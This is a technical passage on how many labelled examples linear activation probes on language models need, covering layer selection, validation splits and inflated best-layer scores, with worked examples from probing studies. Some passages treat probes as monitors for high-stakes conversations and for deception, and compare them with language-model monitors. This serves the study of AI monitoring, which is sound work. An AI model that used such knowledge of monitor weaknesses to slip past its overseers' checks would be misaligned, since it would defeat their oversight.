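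Even a weak probe can produce useful training labels. Galatolo and Beloucif compared models trained on labels from a probe, itself trained on 500 examples, with models trained directly on human labels. On HH-RLHF, with a standard training method, using the probe's labels worked better than using 1,000 human labels for four of five models, but worse than using 2,500 for all five. The probe was right only about 60% of the time, but it could label 50,000 pairs at almost no cost, so its labels were as useful as somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels.

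Their measurements also show why the separation s needs careful estimation. For Llama 2 on Nectar, they report class means 3.73 standard deviations apart. In the two-cluster model, the best probe would then be right 97% of the time, but the measured accuracy was 78.3%, which corresponds to s = 1.6.

One possible reason is the sampling noise in the two estimated means, which adds about 4d/n to their squared distance. With d = 1,024 and 250 examples in each class, two identical classes would appear about 2.9 standard deviations apart. To predict the number of labels needed, it is therefore better to find the direction on one set of examples and measure the separation along it on another.

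### Different ways of combining tokens

The way a probe combines tokens also affects its learning curve. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They used layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B (d = 8,192) and trained on conversations written by GPT-4o.

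The mean probe, which applies a linear probe to the average activation vector, scored highest with small training sets. The softmax and attention probes overtook it once there were enough examples. The softmax probe counts tokens with high scores more heavily, while the attention probe learns a second vector of 8,192 weights that sets how much each token counts. The softmax probe has no more trainable weights than the mean probe, so the number of weights alone can't explain why it needed more labels.

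McKenzie and colleagues also trained their probes on labelled examples from the evaluation datasets. As few as 32 examples, half from each class, improved the average AUROC. The gains continued up to 256 examples, the largest number they report in the main text, and the probes eventually outscored a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Because these probes had already been trained on synthetic conversations, the results don't show how many examples are needed to train a probe from scratch.

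Whether there are enough labels also depends on how performance is measured. The attention probe's average AUROC was above 0.95 on the development data, but on the test data the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. A probe trained on a few hundred labels may be accurate enough to serve as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a slower check, but not to act on its own.

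### Measured numbers against the bounds

The next table compares these experiments with two of the earlier results. In the worst case for a perfectly separable property, an average error of 5% takes 20 examples per coordinate. The general rate d/ε² gives 400 examples per coordinate at ε = 0.05, before multiplying by an unknown constant.

| Study | Model and layer | d | Training labels | Result | 20d | 400d |
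|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | BERT | 768 | 1,024 | Detected a gap of about 13 points | 15,000 | 307,000 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 3,584 | Up to 1,024 | AUROC 0.76 (grammaticality) and 0.99 (Italy) from single features | 72,000 | 1.4 million |
| Galatolo and Beloucif | Qwen 3 0.6B, three middle layers | 1,024 per layer | 500 pairs | Accuracy 58% to 75% | 20,000 | 410,000 |
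| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B, layer 31 | 8,192 | 32 to 256, after synthetic training | AUROC improved from 32 onwards | 164,000 | 3.3 million |

All four experiments used far fewer labels than either result would require, and three used fewer labels than coordinates. An experimenter who waited for 20 examples per coordinate would therefore often collect many more labels than a useful probe needs. The experiments don't contradict the theorems, which concern the hardest sources.

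But none of the results in the table is an excess error. To measure it, an experimenter would have to know how well the best linear probe at the same layer performs, which takes far more labels than the experiment itself. A common substitute is to double the training set and see whether the score improves. This works poorly when the signal is weak.

In the running case with two round clusters and s = 1, for example, the best probe misclassifies 30.9% of examples. The mass-mean probe misclassifies about 46.6% after training on 500 examples and 45.2% after 1,000. An experimenter who saw a gain of only 1.4 points might conclude that more examples would not help, when the error was still 14 points above the minimum. Getting within five points of the minimum takes about 18,000 examples. A small gain from doubling the number of examples is better evidence of convergence when the score is already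 high, or when gains have shrunk over several doublings in a row.

### Reporting the labels needed to reach a target

Most probing papers report a score at one training-set size. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, argue that this can favour the wrong representation, and propose reporting the number of labels needed to reach a chosen loss. They call this number the ε sample complexity:

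smallest n such that L(n) ≤ ε

L(n) is the expected loss on fresh examples of a probe trained on n examples, averaged over possible training sets. The usual practice is to fix n and measure the loss. Whitney and colleagues instead fix a target loss and use the learning curve to find the n needed to reach it.

They illustrate the problem with an invented example. One representation is the correct label with occasional random errors, so a probe can use it at once, but the errors limit its accuracy. Another determines the label exactly, but a probe needs about d examples to decode it. The first representation therefore looks better than the second when there are few labels, but worse when there are many.

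The same thing happened in an experiment with real data. Whitney and colleagues predicted the part of speech of each word from three layers of ELMo, an early language model, using activation vectors with 4,096 coordinates. Their probes were neural networks that chose among 48 categories, so the numbers are not directly comparable with those for two-class linear probes. Lower loss is better, and a loss of 0.1 means the probe typically gives the correct category a probability of about 90%.

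| ELMo layer | Loss with 461 examples | Loss with 474,838 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.17 | more than 474,838 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 237,967 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 474,838 |

With 461 examples, layers 0 and 1 seem equally good and layer 2 looks clearly worse. With 474,838, layer 2 is almost as good as layer 1, and layer 0 is far behind. Layers 1 and 2 differ more clearly in the last column than in their final losses, since layer 2 needed about twice as many examples to reach the target.

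Reaching the target at layer 1 took about 58 examples per coordinate, many more than in the language-model experiments above. The task had more categories and a strict target, and the neural network probes could fit the training data more flexibly. Even so, the result shows that a few hundred labels are not always enough for activations with thousands of coordinates.

Whitney and colleagues also propose surplus description length, which adds up how far the loss is above the target ε at every training-set size until it reaches ε. This measure therefore depends on how quickly the probe improves before reaching the target, whereas ε sample complexity depends only on the training-set size needed to reach it. For a target of 0.1, the surplus description length was about 2,800 at layer 1 and 7,100 at layer 2.

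Both measures show when there is too little data. If no probe reaches the target, the experimenter reports that more labels are needed than are available, as with layer 0, instead of ranking layers that all perform badly. The experimenter has to set the target according to the intended use. Whitney and colleagues give the example of an object detector that needs to be right 80% of the time, for which the best representation is the one that reaches 80% with the fewest labels.

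The definition works equally well with the error rate in place of the loss. In that case, the 2,100 examples calculated earlier for a 5% error at s = 4 are a prediction of the mass-mean probe's ε sample complexity. Unlike a PAC bound, the measure describes an average over training sets. It also depends on the fitting method and its settings, so the experimenter should report those too.

To estimate how many labels a probe needs, an experimenter can train it at a few training set sizes, find the two between which the loss crosses the target, and search more finely there. This procedure assumes that more labels never make a probe worse on average. Double descent can violate that assumption, so an unpenalised probe might reach the target, miss it with more labels, and then reach it again.

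The ELMo results imply that the oracle layer can change with the size of the training set. An experimenter who picks a layer using 500 labels and then collects 50,000 more should compare the layers again before training the final probe.

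## What choosing among layers adds to the examples needed

Training a probe at all 32 layers and keeping the best one requires far fewer than 32 times as many labels as training a single probe. The training set hardly has to grow. In the running case, about 7,000 validation examples are enough to choose a layer within five percentage points of the oracle layer, whatever the property, and a few hundred can be enough when the probes at different layers mostly agree.

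### From one probe to 32

Suppose we fit one probe at each of L layers and test each probe on n validation examples not used for fitting. A probe's validation error is the share of these examples it gets wrong.

1. Every probe is fixed before the validation examples arrive, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each one separately. A probe's validation error differs from its true error by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²).
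2. The chance that this happens to at least one of the L probes is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2L·exp(−2nt²). This step is called the union bound. It holds even though all the probes face the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones.
3. Setting this sum equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2L/δ) / (2t²)

4. With probability at least 1 − δ, every validation error is now within t of the true error. The winning probe's true error is at most its validation error plus t. Its validation error is no higher than the oracle layer's, which is at most the oracle layer's true error plus t. The winner's true error is therefore at most 2t above the oracle layer's.

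A result of this kind is called an oracle inequality. In the lecture slides *Machine Learning*, Tang (2026) uses the same steps for a classifier chosen by its training error.

To lose at most ε = 0.05 by choosing the wrong layer, we need t = 0.025. The table gives the number of validation examples for δ = 0.01.

| Candidates | Validation examples |
|---|---|
| 1 probe, measured but not compared | 4,240 |
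| 32 layers | 7,010 |
| 80 layers, as in Llama-3.3-70B | 7,740 |
| 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of 32 layers | 9,780 |

Most of the examples are needed to measure even one probe this precisely. Each additional 555 examples halve every probe's chance of a misleading score, so twice as many probes can be compared at the same overall risk. The number of examples needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of probes.

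The guarantee still requires the extra examples. With 4,240 examples, choosing among 32 layers instead of using one fixed in advance raises the union bound on the failure probability from 1% to 32%. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of 20 classifiers, each with a 5% chance of a misleading score. Those chances add up to 100%, so the union bound no longer guarantees anything.

### Counting the candidates

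L has to include every probe compared on the validation set, not just one per layer. Comparing every combination of 32 layers, 4 token positions and 5 penalty strengths means choosing among 640 candidates, which takes about 9,410 validation examples.

Searching in stages doesn't reduce the number of combinations the union bound has to cover. Suppose the experimenter first picks a layer, then tries the 4 token positions at that layer, and finally tries the 5 penalties. This takes at most 41 evaluations, but the bound still has to cover all 640 combinations because the validation scores determine which ones are evaluated. If cross-validation within the training set picks the penalty instead, the validation set doesn't influence that choice, so only 128 candidates remain and 8,120 examples are enough.

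Candidates are harder to count when the experimenter looks at the scores and then thinks of a new kind of probe, because there is no list of the probes the experimenter would have tried after seeing different scores. Dive into Deep Learning calls the resulting problem adaptive overfitting and recommends keeping several test sets, so that each can become a validation set after use. Using newly labelled examples for each round of ideas solves the problem in the same way.

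Candidates don't all have to share the cost equally. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi (2002), in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, analyse a rule that adds √(ln k/m) to the validation error of the kth candidate on a list, where m is the number of validation examples, and then picks the lowest total. On average, the winner's true error exceeds that of the kth candidate by at most

√(ln k/m) + 1/√(2m)

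With 7,010 validation examples, this is 2.2 percentage points for the fourth candidate and 3.1 for the 32nd. The list of candidates can be infinitely long, and an experimenter who expects the middle layers to be best can put them first, provided the order doesn't depend on the validation data.

### Why the training set hardly grows

Training has to succeed at only one layer. Consider the layer whose best possible linear probe has the lowest error of all. With a limited training set, the probe actually fitted there may not be the most accurate of the 32, so this layer isn't necessarily the oracle layer. But the oracle layer's probe is at least as good as the one fitted there, so

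winner's true error ≤ lowest error of any linear probe at any layer + excess error at that one layer + 2t

The excess errors at the other 31 layers don't appear in the bound. A badly trained probe at one of those layers has a high true error, which will normally show up on the validation set. The model and the property determine which layer is best in principle before anyone draws a training example, even though the experimenter doesn't know which layer it is. A training guarantee for a single fixed layer therefore applies to that layer without a union bound.

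The total requirement is the sum of two terms:

(training examples for one layer, which may grow with d) + ln(2L/δ)/(2t²)

Using the general agnostic rate with its unknown constant set to 1, this is about 1.64 million training examples plus 7,010 validation examples. The two tolerances add up, so these examples keep the selected probe within ten percentage points of the best linear probe at any layer. Halving both tolerances reduces the total to five points but takes about four times as many training and validation examples. Multiplying the original training requirement by 32 would give 52 million.

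Training a probe takes far fewer examples when the signal is strong. For two round clusters, the predicted number of training examples for an excess error of five points was 7,900 at s = 2 and 190 at s = 6. With a strong signal, choosing a layer could therefore take more examples than training the probes, at least according to the union bound.

Some experiments need well-trained probes at every layer, for example when researchers plot accuracy against depth to see where a property emerges. Covering all 32 layers barely increases the number of training examples needed, because a union bound over the layers only replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(L/δ) in the general rate. This raises D + ln(1/δ) from about 4,102 to 4,105.

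### Choosing by training error

It might seem possible to save the validation labels by keeping the layer with the lowest training error. In the uniform convergence theorem, comparing L layers multiplies the failure probability by L:

4L·Π(2n)·exp(−t²n/8)

The logarithm of Π(2n) is at most D·ln(2en/D), which is about 56,000 in the running case. Choosing among 32 layers adds ln 32 ≈ 3.5 to this. That raises the number of examples required, about 720 million, by about 48,000, or less than 0.01%.

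Bartlett and colleagues derive a similar bound for choosing by training error plus a penalty for complexity. With a million examples at every layer, the dimension contributes 0.244 to their bound on the average excess error, and the choice among 32 layers contributes 0.003.

Choosing among layers adds almost nothing to the number of examples needed, but only because the dimension term is already so large. With only 3,000 examples, we can't distinguish the layers by training error, as Cover's theorem showed. Adding a penalty based on VC dimension doesn't help, because d is the same at every layer, so the penalty would leave the ranking unchanged.

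Kearns, Mansour and colleagues describe two types of model selection problem. Any method based on penalised training error has a large error on at least one of them, while selection on held-out data has a small error on both. *Distribution-free Deviation Bounds of Learning via Model Selection with Cross-validation Risk Estimation* gives conditions under which selecting a model by validation has tighter guarantees than minimising training error over all the candidates at once.

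### Using the validation set to report the winner's error

The 7,010 validation examples used to select a layer can also be used to estimate its true error. With 99% probability, the validation errors of all 32 layers, including the selected one, are within 2.5 percentage points of their true errors. If the selected layer's validation error is 8%, the experimenter can report a true error between 5.5% and 10.5% without labelling more examples.

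On a separate test set, the same precision takes 4,240 examples, because only one fixed probe is then being measured. That is about 2,770 fewer than on a set also used to choose the layer, a difference of ln L/(2t²). If a tolerance of 0.05 is enough for the report, a separate set needs 1,060 examples and a shared one needs 1,750, but the separate set's labels are in addition to those used for choosing.

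A test set also gives a valid measurement even if the experimenter has miscounted the candidates. It removes the optimistic bias in the winner's score that comes from selecting it, whereas the guarantee only limits that bias to at most t.

### Layers that seldom disagree

The union bound allows for scores that are each as noisy as a coin toss, with unrelated noise in different scores. But probes on neighbouring layers often make the same mistakes. Only the prompts that exactly one of two probes gets right affect which probe scores higher, as in McNemar's test.

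To use this, compare each layer directly with the oracle layer. Let Δ be the difference between their true errors, and let q again be the share of such prompts. The worse layer can win only if it makes no more mistakes than the oracle layer on the validation set. Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, limits the chance of this to

exp(−nΔ²/(2q + 2Δ/3))

If q is the same for every layer that is more than ε worse than the oracle layer, a union bound over the other L − 1 layers gives

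n = (2q + 2ε/3)·ln((L − 1)/δ)/ε²

In the running case, this is about 750 validation examples at q = 10%, 1,390 at 20% and 2,040 at 30%. Comparing 1,024 attention heads instead of 32 layers at q = 10% would take about 1,080 examples.

Very poor layers may disagree with the oracle layer much more often, but they also have a larger Δ. A layer that is 45 points worse and disagrees on 55% of prompts takes fewer examples to rule out than one that is 5 points worse and disagrees on 10%. The layers only slightly more than ε worse than the oracle layer therefore determine how many examples are needed.

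Low error rates reduce the requirement in the same way, because q can't exceed the sum of the two probes' errors. If the oracle layer's error is 2%, a layer that is five points worse has an error of 7%, so q is at most 9% and about 690 examples are enough. If the oracle layer makes no mistakes, a rival can tie with it only by also making none. A probe with a true error above 5% has less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of making no mistakes on 157 examples, so that many are enough to rule out all 31 rivals with 99% probability.

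With two classes, exactly one of two probes is right whenever their predictions differ. An experimenter can therefore estimate the disagreement rate q between two layers by running the fitted probes on unlabelled prompts. To choose between the two layers, the experimenter needs labels only for the prompts on which the probes disagree, about 75 of every 750 at q = 10%. Those labels show which layer is better, but not how accurate it is.

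Statisticians have developed this approach in more general forms. *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"* (2007) combines Bernstein's inequality with a union bound over a finite collection to obtain an oracle inequality for selection on held-out data. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares each candidate with the best possible classifier of any kind. It assumes that few inputs have nearly even odds of belonging to either class, and an exponent α describes how few. The variance of the comparison is then at most a constant times the candidate's excess over the best classifier, raised to the power α/(1 + α). With Bernstein's inequality, the number of validation examples grows as

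1/ε^((2 + α)/(1 + α))

which lies between 1/ε² at α = 0 and 1/ε for very large α. This helps only when some layer's probe comes close to the best possible classifier. If even the best layer falls well short of it, the excess is large for every candidate and so is the bound on the variance.

*Aggregated Hold-Out* (2019) uses a similar assumption for a method that repeats the selection on several random splits and takes a majority vote among the winners. Its guarantee multiplies the oracle's excess error over the best possible classifier by 3, or by any constant above 2 if other terms increase. If the oracle layer is 4 points worse than the best possible classifier, a factor of 3 allows the vote to be 12 points worse, plus a remainder. The simple union bound allows 9 points with 7,010 examples, so the bound with the faster rate isn't always tighter.

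These results all concern the error of the chosen probe. Finding out which layer is best can take far more labels. If the two best layers differ by half a percentage point, the union bound requires about 700,000 validation examples to be sure of picking the better one, and the paired bound requires about 33,000 even with q = 5%. Such small differences matter to a researcher who wants to claim that a property is clearest at layer 17, but not to someone who only needs an accurate monitor.

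### Dividing a fixed number of labels

In practice the total number of labels is often fixed, and the experimenter has to decide how many to hold back for validation. Suppose the excess error from training is a/√n_train and the loss from choosing a layer is b/√n_val. Moving one label from training to validation raises the first term by about a/(2·n_train^(3/2)) and lowers the second by about b/(2·n_val^(3/2)). At the best split these changes are equal, so

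n_val/n_train = (b/a)^(2/3)

The union bound gives b² = 2·ln(2L/δ), or about 17.5 in the running case. For training, a² is proportional to the dimension. If we set the unknown constant to 1, validation should take about 14% of the labels at d = 4,096. If the effective dimension is 50, training needs fewer examples, and the best share for validation rises to about 41%. These shares don't depend on the total number of labels, because both terms shrink at the same rate as labels are added.

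The exact split makes little difference near the optimum. The table shows how far the sum of the two terms exceeds its minimum for several splits.

| Validation share | Dimension 4,096 | Effective dimension 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 31% |
| 20% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 30% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 20% | 1% |

An experimenter who doesn't know the effective dimension can hold back 20% to 30% of the examples and lose at most about a tenth in either case. This range includes the 80/20 split, which *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2025) describes as a convention.

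*A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation* (Kearns, 1997) derives a formula of the same form for choosing the number of parameters in a model. In its main example, the target divides the interval from 0 to 1 into s equal segments with alternating labels. The ratio of validation to training examples is ((log m)/s)^(1/3), where m is the total number of labels. The logarithm comes from a union bound over the candidate models. The cube root matches the formula above, since (b/a)^(2/3) is the cube root of b²/a². With 10,000 labels, the share used for validation is 52% for s = 10, 34% for s = 100 and 19% for s = 1,000.

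Kearns warns against taking these percentages literally, because the derivation sets unknown constants to 1. The choice of a² above has the same weakness. In Kearns's experiments, with 5,000 examples and 30% of the labels corrupted, holding back about 10% of the examples worked nearly as well as the best share for s = 10, 100 and 500. At s = 10, any share from 10% to 50% was nearly optimal, but at s = 100, 50% was clearly too large.

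This suggests that the union bound overstates how much validation data a comparison needs. The paired bound for layers supports this. At q = 10%, if we ignore the smaller term in the formula, b² falls from 17.5 to about 1.6, and the best validation share falls from 14% to 7% at dimension 4,096 and from 41% to 24% at dimension 50.

Isabelle Guyon proposed a different rule in 1997, which *Sample Observed Effects* (2021) quotes as making the validation fraction inversely proportional to the square root of the number of adjustable parameters. In *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation*, Amari, Murata and colleagues (1997) attribute this square-root scaling to Kearns as well, although Kearns's formula for the interval problem has a cube root. They use the validation set to decide when to stop training a neural network, and their own result is a validation fraction of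 about 1/√(2p) for p parameters, or 7% at p = 100.

If both terms fall as 1/n instead of 1/√n, minimising A/n_train + B/n_val gives n_val/n_train = √(B/A), where A is proportional to the number of parameters, p. *Optimal Ratio for Data Splitting* (Joseph, 2022) derives a training-to-test ratio of √p : 1 from a similar expression. That ratio is meant for reporting the error of a linear regression, with a low average and a low variance, rather than for choosing among models.

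| Rule | Purpose | Share held back at 4,096 | Share held back at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound over 32 layers | Choosing a layer | 14% | 41% |
| Kearns, with 100,000 labels | Choosing a model's size | 14% | 41% |
| Joseph | Reporting one model's error | 1.5% | 12% |
| Amari and colleagues | Deciding when to stop training | 1.1% | 10% |

Dubbs (2021) has a different aim and reaches the opposite advice. It looks for the split at which a linear regression's test error comes closest to the noise in the data. The training set then grows only as m^(2/3), where m is the total number of examples. With 50 coordinates and a million examples, the training set has about 126,000 examples, which leaves 87% for testing. This split makes sense for measuring noise but would be a poor way to train a probe.

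Joseph also points out that a heavily regularised model can have far fewer effective parameters than nominal ones. This is a reason to base the split for penalised probes on the effective dimension instead of d, and so to hold back more of the examples than the formulas give for d = 4,096.

Holding back too many examples also means comparing the layers using probes trained on a smaller set. In Joseph's concrete-strength example, a random forest did better than Gaussian process regression with a 50:50 split but not with a 90:10 split, although the best of the four methods was the same in both cases. The oracle layer can also change with the size of the training set, as it did in the ELMo results.

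After choosing a layer, the experimenter can add the validation examples to the training set and refit the probe. The refitted probe is usually better, but the validation guarantee applies to the earlier probe. Cross-validation uses every label for both training and validation. In *Beating the Hold-Out*, Blum, Kalai and Langford argue that it estimates error more accurately than a single held-out set without reducing the number of training examples. Cross-validation is most useful when labels are scarce, since 7,000 validation examples may be more than the experimenter has in total.

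## How much choosing the best layer inflates the score

The winning layer's validation score is usually too high, because a layer is more likely to win if it happens to do well on those particular examples. This excess is the selection optimism. With 32 layers and 7,010 validation examples, a union bound shows that it is at most 2.5 percentage points with 99% probability, but researchers often choose a layer using far fewer examples. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict what kind of event comes next in a story, and chose one layer per model using 100 stories. With 32 layers and 100 examples, the bound rises to about 21 points. The average inflation is smaller, because the bound also covers unlucky cases.

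### Thirty-two equally good probes

Suppose that 32 probes, one per layer, are each right on 80% of fresh examples and make independent errors. On 100 validation examples, each score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The highest score is therefore about 88% on average, roughly 8 points above the probe's true accuracy. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation falls to 1.3 points and the inflation to 2.6 points.

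In this example, using the winning layer does no harm because every layer is equally good, but its reported score is too high. A rival method with a true accuracy of 85% would usually look worse than the winner if the experimenter tested it only once. Deeper models also have an advantage because they have more layers to choose from. With 100 examples, the best of 80 such probes would score about 1.4 points higher than the best of 32.

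The maximum is misleading even when the activations contain no information about the labels. Hai and Li give the exact variance of the AUROC of a useless probe on n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples:

(n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12·n₊·n₋)

With 50 examples in each class, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of 0.058 around its true value of 0.5. The best of 32 independent useless probes would then have an AUROC of about 0.62 on average.

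*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows the effect on real layers by shuffling the training labels of probes that predict whether an answer to a medical question is correct. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.557 over 16 combinations of model and writing style and reached 0.622 in one of them. With the correct labels, the probes scored between 0.71 and 0.77, so the signal was real, but 0.5 would have been too low a baseline for the best layer.

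### Why real layers inflate the score less

Probes at neighbouring layers tend to misclassify the same prompts, so their scores rise and fall together. One layer can score highest by luck only because of mistakes that the layers don't share.

Let q again be the share of prompts that exactly one of two probes gets right. If the two probes are equally accurate, the difference between their scores on n prompts has variance q/n. Each probe contributes half of this, so the part of a layer's score that it doesn't share with the others has a standard deviation of √(q/(2n)). If q is the same for every pair of the 32 layers,

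inflation ≈ 2.07·√(q/(2n))

Independent probes with 80% accuracy have q = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, which gives the 8 points calculated above. The last column of the table gives the effective number of candidates, which is the number of independent probes that would produce the same inflation.

| Share q | Inflation with 100 examples | Inflation with 1,000 examples | Effective number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
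| 32% (independent) | 8.3 points | 2.6 points | 32 |
| 20% | 6.5 points | 2.1 points | 12 |
| 10% | 4.6 points | 1.5 points | 5 |
| 5% | 3.3 points | 1.0 points | 3 |
| 2% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points | 2 |

In a real network, q is smaller for neighbouring layers than for distant ones, so a single value is a simplification.

The inflation also shrinks when the layers differ in quality. Suppose one layer's probe is right 80% of the time and the other 31 are right 60% of the time. On 100 examples, the best of those 31 would score about 70% on average. The better probe would nearly always score highest, so the selected score would be almost unbiased.

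Inflation is therefore largest when many layers are nearly tied for first place. Such ties are common, but they often occur at scores so high that little inflation is possible. If a probe's true accuracy is 99%, its validation score can overstate it by at most one point. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, for example, layers 11 to 20 all had a cross-validated AUROC of at least 0.996 for deception.

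### What the experiments measured

Several experiments from 2026 let us compare the best layer's score with a score that the selection did not affect. Jeon, Cho and Suh (*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, 2026) fitted probes to the internal stages of six networks that process EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (*Character Information in Language Models*, 2026) studied what 16 language models encode about the spelling of words. Carmichael (*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, 2026) trained probes to predict a language model's errors on individual tokens. Lee and colleagues also tested whether selection had inflated the scores of their hallucination probes.

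| Study | Data that chose the layer | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Test set | Test score of the layer chosen on validation data | 0.034 on average, at most 0.191 |
| Acharya and colleagues | All three cross-validation folds | Layer chosen without the fold that scores it | 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task |
| Lee and colleagues | Five-fold cross-validation | Nested cross-validation | At most 0.010 |
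| Carmichael | Validation set | Test set | 4.3% of the score on average, at most 14.1% |

The measure that Jeon and colleagues used is never negative, because no layer's test score can exceed the highest one. If the validation and test sets are the same size and come from the same source, the measure's average equals the selection optimism, because a layer chosen on either set has the same true score on average.

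Most of the inflation in their results came from one of three datasets. The next table averages their published results for each dataset over 12 cases (six networks, each with trained and with random weights). The researchers' own network has 12 stages, so for comparison the table also gives the approximate inflation for 12 equally good, independent stages.

| Dataset | Test windows (five seconds each) | Expected from 12 independent stages | Measured |
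|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA, Alzheimer's disease | 159 | 0.041 | 0.075 |
| BCI IV 2a, imagined movement | 1,152 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Lee2019, imagined movement | 2,600 | 0.018 | 0.011 |

For the two larger datasets, the measured inflation is below the estimate for independent stages, as expected if the stages misclassify many of the same examples. For APAVA it is nearly twice the estimate, probably because the 159 windows come from only four people and all of a person's windows have the same diagnosis. A stage that happens to suit those four people can score very well on the test set but poorly on the people in the validation set.

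The inflation changed some conclusions. In 9 of the 36 cases, an intermediate stage chosen on test data scored higher than the network's output stage, but the stage chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 lower than the output stage. For one network on APAVA, the difference from the output stage was +0.006 when the stage was chosen on test data and -0.139 when it was chosen on validation data. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the intermediate stages' advantage in these cases was an artefact.

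This shows that the evidence for an advantage was unreliable, not that the intermediate stages were worse. The output stage was one of the candidates, so the truly best stage must be at least as good. The deficit of 0.139 shows how poor a choice based on 157 validation windows can be. In another case, near-ties on the validation set led to different choices of stage in two runs, and the measured benefit of pretraining was 0.011 in one and 0.104 in the other.

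Acharya and colleagues compared 12 layers on about 800 examples per task. At 80% accuracy, choosing the best of 12 independent and equally good layers would inflate the score by about 2.3 points. They measured 0.1 to 1.9 points, which is about what one would expect if the layers share many mistakes. Before the experiment, they decided to restate their preliminary results if the inflation exceeded 3 points on average and grew with the depth of the model, but neither happened. The lack of a trend with depth is unsurprising, because they probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model. An earlier version of their method probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more candidates.

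Carmichael's 4.3% is a relative gap in a correlation, not in accuracy. The correlation is between the probe's score and the model's error on each token, after controlling for the model's confidence and the length of the activation vector. For a typical correlation of 0.25, a gap of 4.3% is about 0.01. The average counts gaps in both directions, as the test score was lower than the validation score for nine of the 12 models and slightly higher for the other three. The largest drop was from 0.275 to 0.236. Carmichael attributes this drop partly to the test score being averaged over three training runs of the probe and the validation score over seven.

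Carmichael also argues that the inflation must be small because the scores of each model's three best layers differed by less than 0.015. Close scores mean that the choice among those layers hardly matters, but all three scores can still be too high. In the example of 32 independent probes and 100 examples, the three best scores would on average be within 3 points of one another, and all three would be inflated by 5 to 8 points. The amount of data is better evidence that the inflation is small, since Carmichael trained the probes on hundreds of thousands of tokens or more.

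The 0.010 from Lee and colleagues is an upper limit on the difference between two procedures. It may not isolate the effect of choosing layers, because they describe the original procedure as already choosing its layers within the training folds. Large inflation would also have been surprising because their smallest dataset had 4,135 examples. At that size, an AUROC of 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.004.

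Sample size explains much of the difference in inflation between these studies. Scores were inflated by several points when the test set was small and came from very few people, and by at most about 2 points for language-model probes with 800 or more examples. No language-model experiment measured the inflation with 100 validation examples.

### Remedies and their cost in labels

A fresh test set removes the inflation but requires 1,060 more labelled examples in the running case. A smaller test set also gives an unbiased score, but a noisy one. With 100 test examples, the score of a probe with 80% accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points. Jung and colleagues kept another 100 stories for their final test.

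Nested cross-validation needs no extra labels. It works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled examples into five parts and set one aside.
2. On the other four parts, use ordinary cross-validation to choose the best layer, then refit that layer's probe on all four.
3. Score this probe on the part set aside. Repeat the procedure for each of the five parts and average the scores.

The examples used to score a probe play no role in choosing its layer, so the choice doesn't inflate the average score. Varma and Simon showed in 2006 why this separation is needed, using simulated data in which the two classes did not differ. After they tuned a classifier by cross-validation, its cross-validated error was often below 30%, although its true error was 50%. Cawley and Talbot found in 2010 that this kind of bias can be as large as the differences between learning methods that researchers are trying to measure.

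Nested cross-validation takes more computing than ordinary cross-validation. With 32 layers and the data split into five parts at both levels, it fits 805 probes instead of 160. Lee and colleagues needed about 30 seconds on one GPU to score every layer by ordinary cross-validation with 5,000 examples, so the nested version should take a few minutes.

The result describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than any one probe. The selection may pick different layers for different held-out parts, and each probe trains on only 80% of the labels. To get the final probe, the experimenter runs the selection once more on all the examples.

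Acharya and colleagues used a version that needs no extra fits. They ran three-fold cross-validation at each layer. To score each fold, they chose the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two. The probes tested on those two folds had also trained on the fold being scored, so its labels could still influence the choice of layer, a problem that full nesting avoids.

Comparing ordinary with nested cross-validation shows how much a choice inflates the score only if both versions make that choice. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the nested version searched only over the number of directions, and the ordinary version fixed that number at eight. The paper concludes from AUROC differences of +0.005 and −0.026 between the two versions that choosing the layer and the number of directions doesn't inflate the score, but these differences are little evidence about the effect of choosing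 a layer.

When the question is whether any layer contains the information at all, a permutation test can answer it without extra labels. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applies one to a scan of 29 layers. It records the highest cross-validated AUROC over the layers, then randomly swaps the labels within each pair of true and false statements and repeats the whole scan. After B such shuffles, the p-value is

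p = (1 + number of shuffles whose maximum is at least the observed one)/(B + 1)

Each shuffle also uses the best of 29 layers, so the comparison accounts for choosing the best layer. None of the 200 shuffles reached the observed value, so p was 1/201, or about 0.005.

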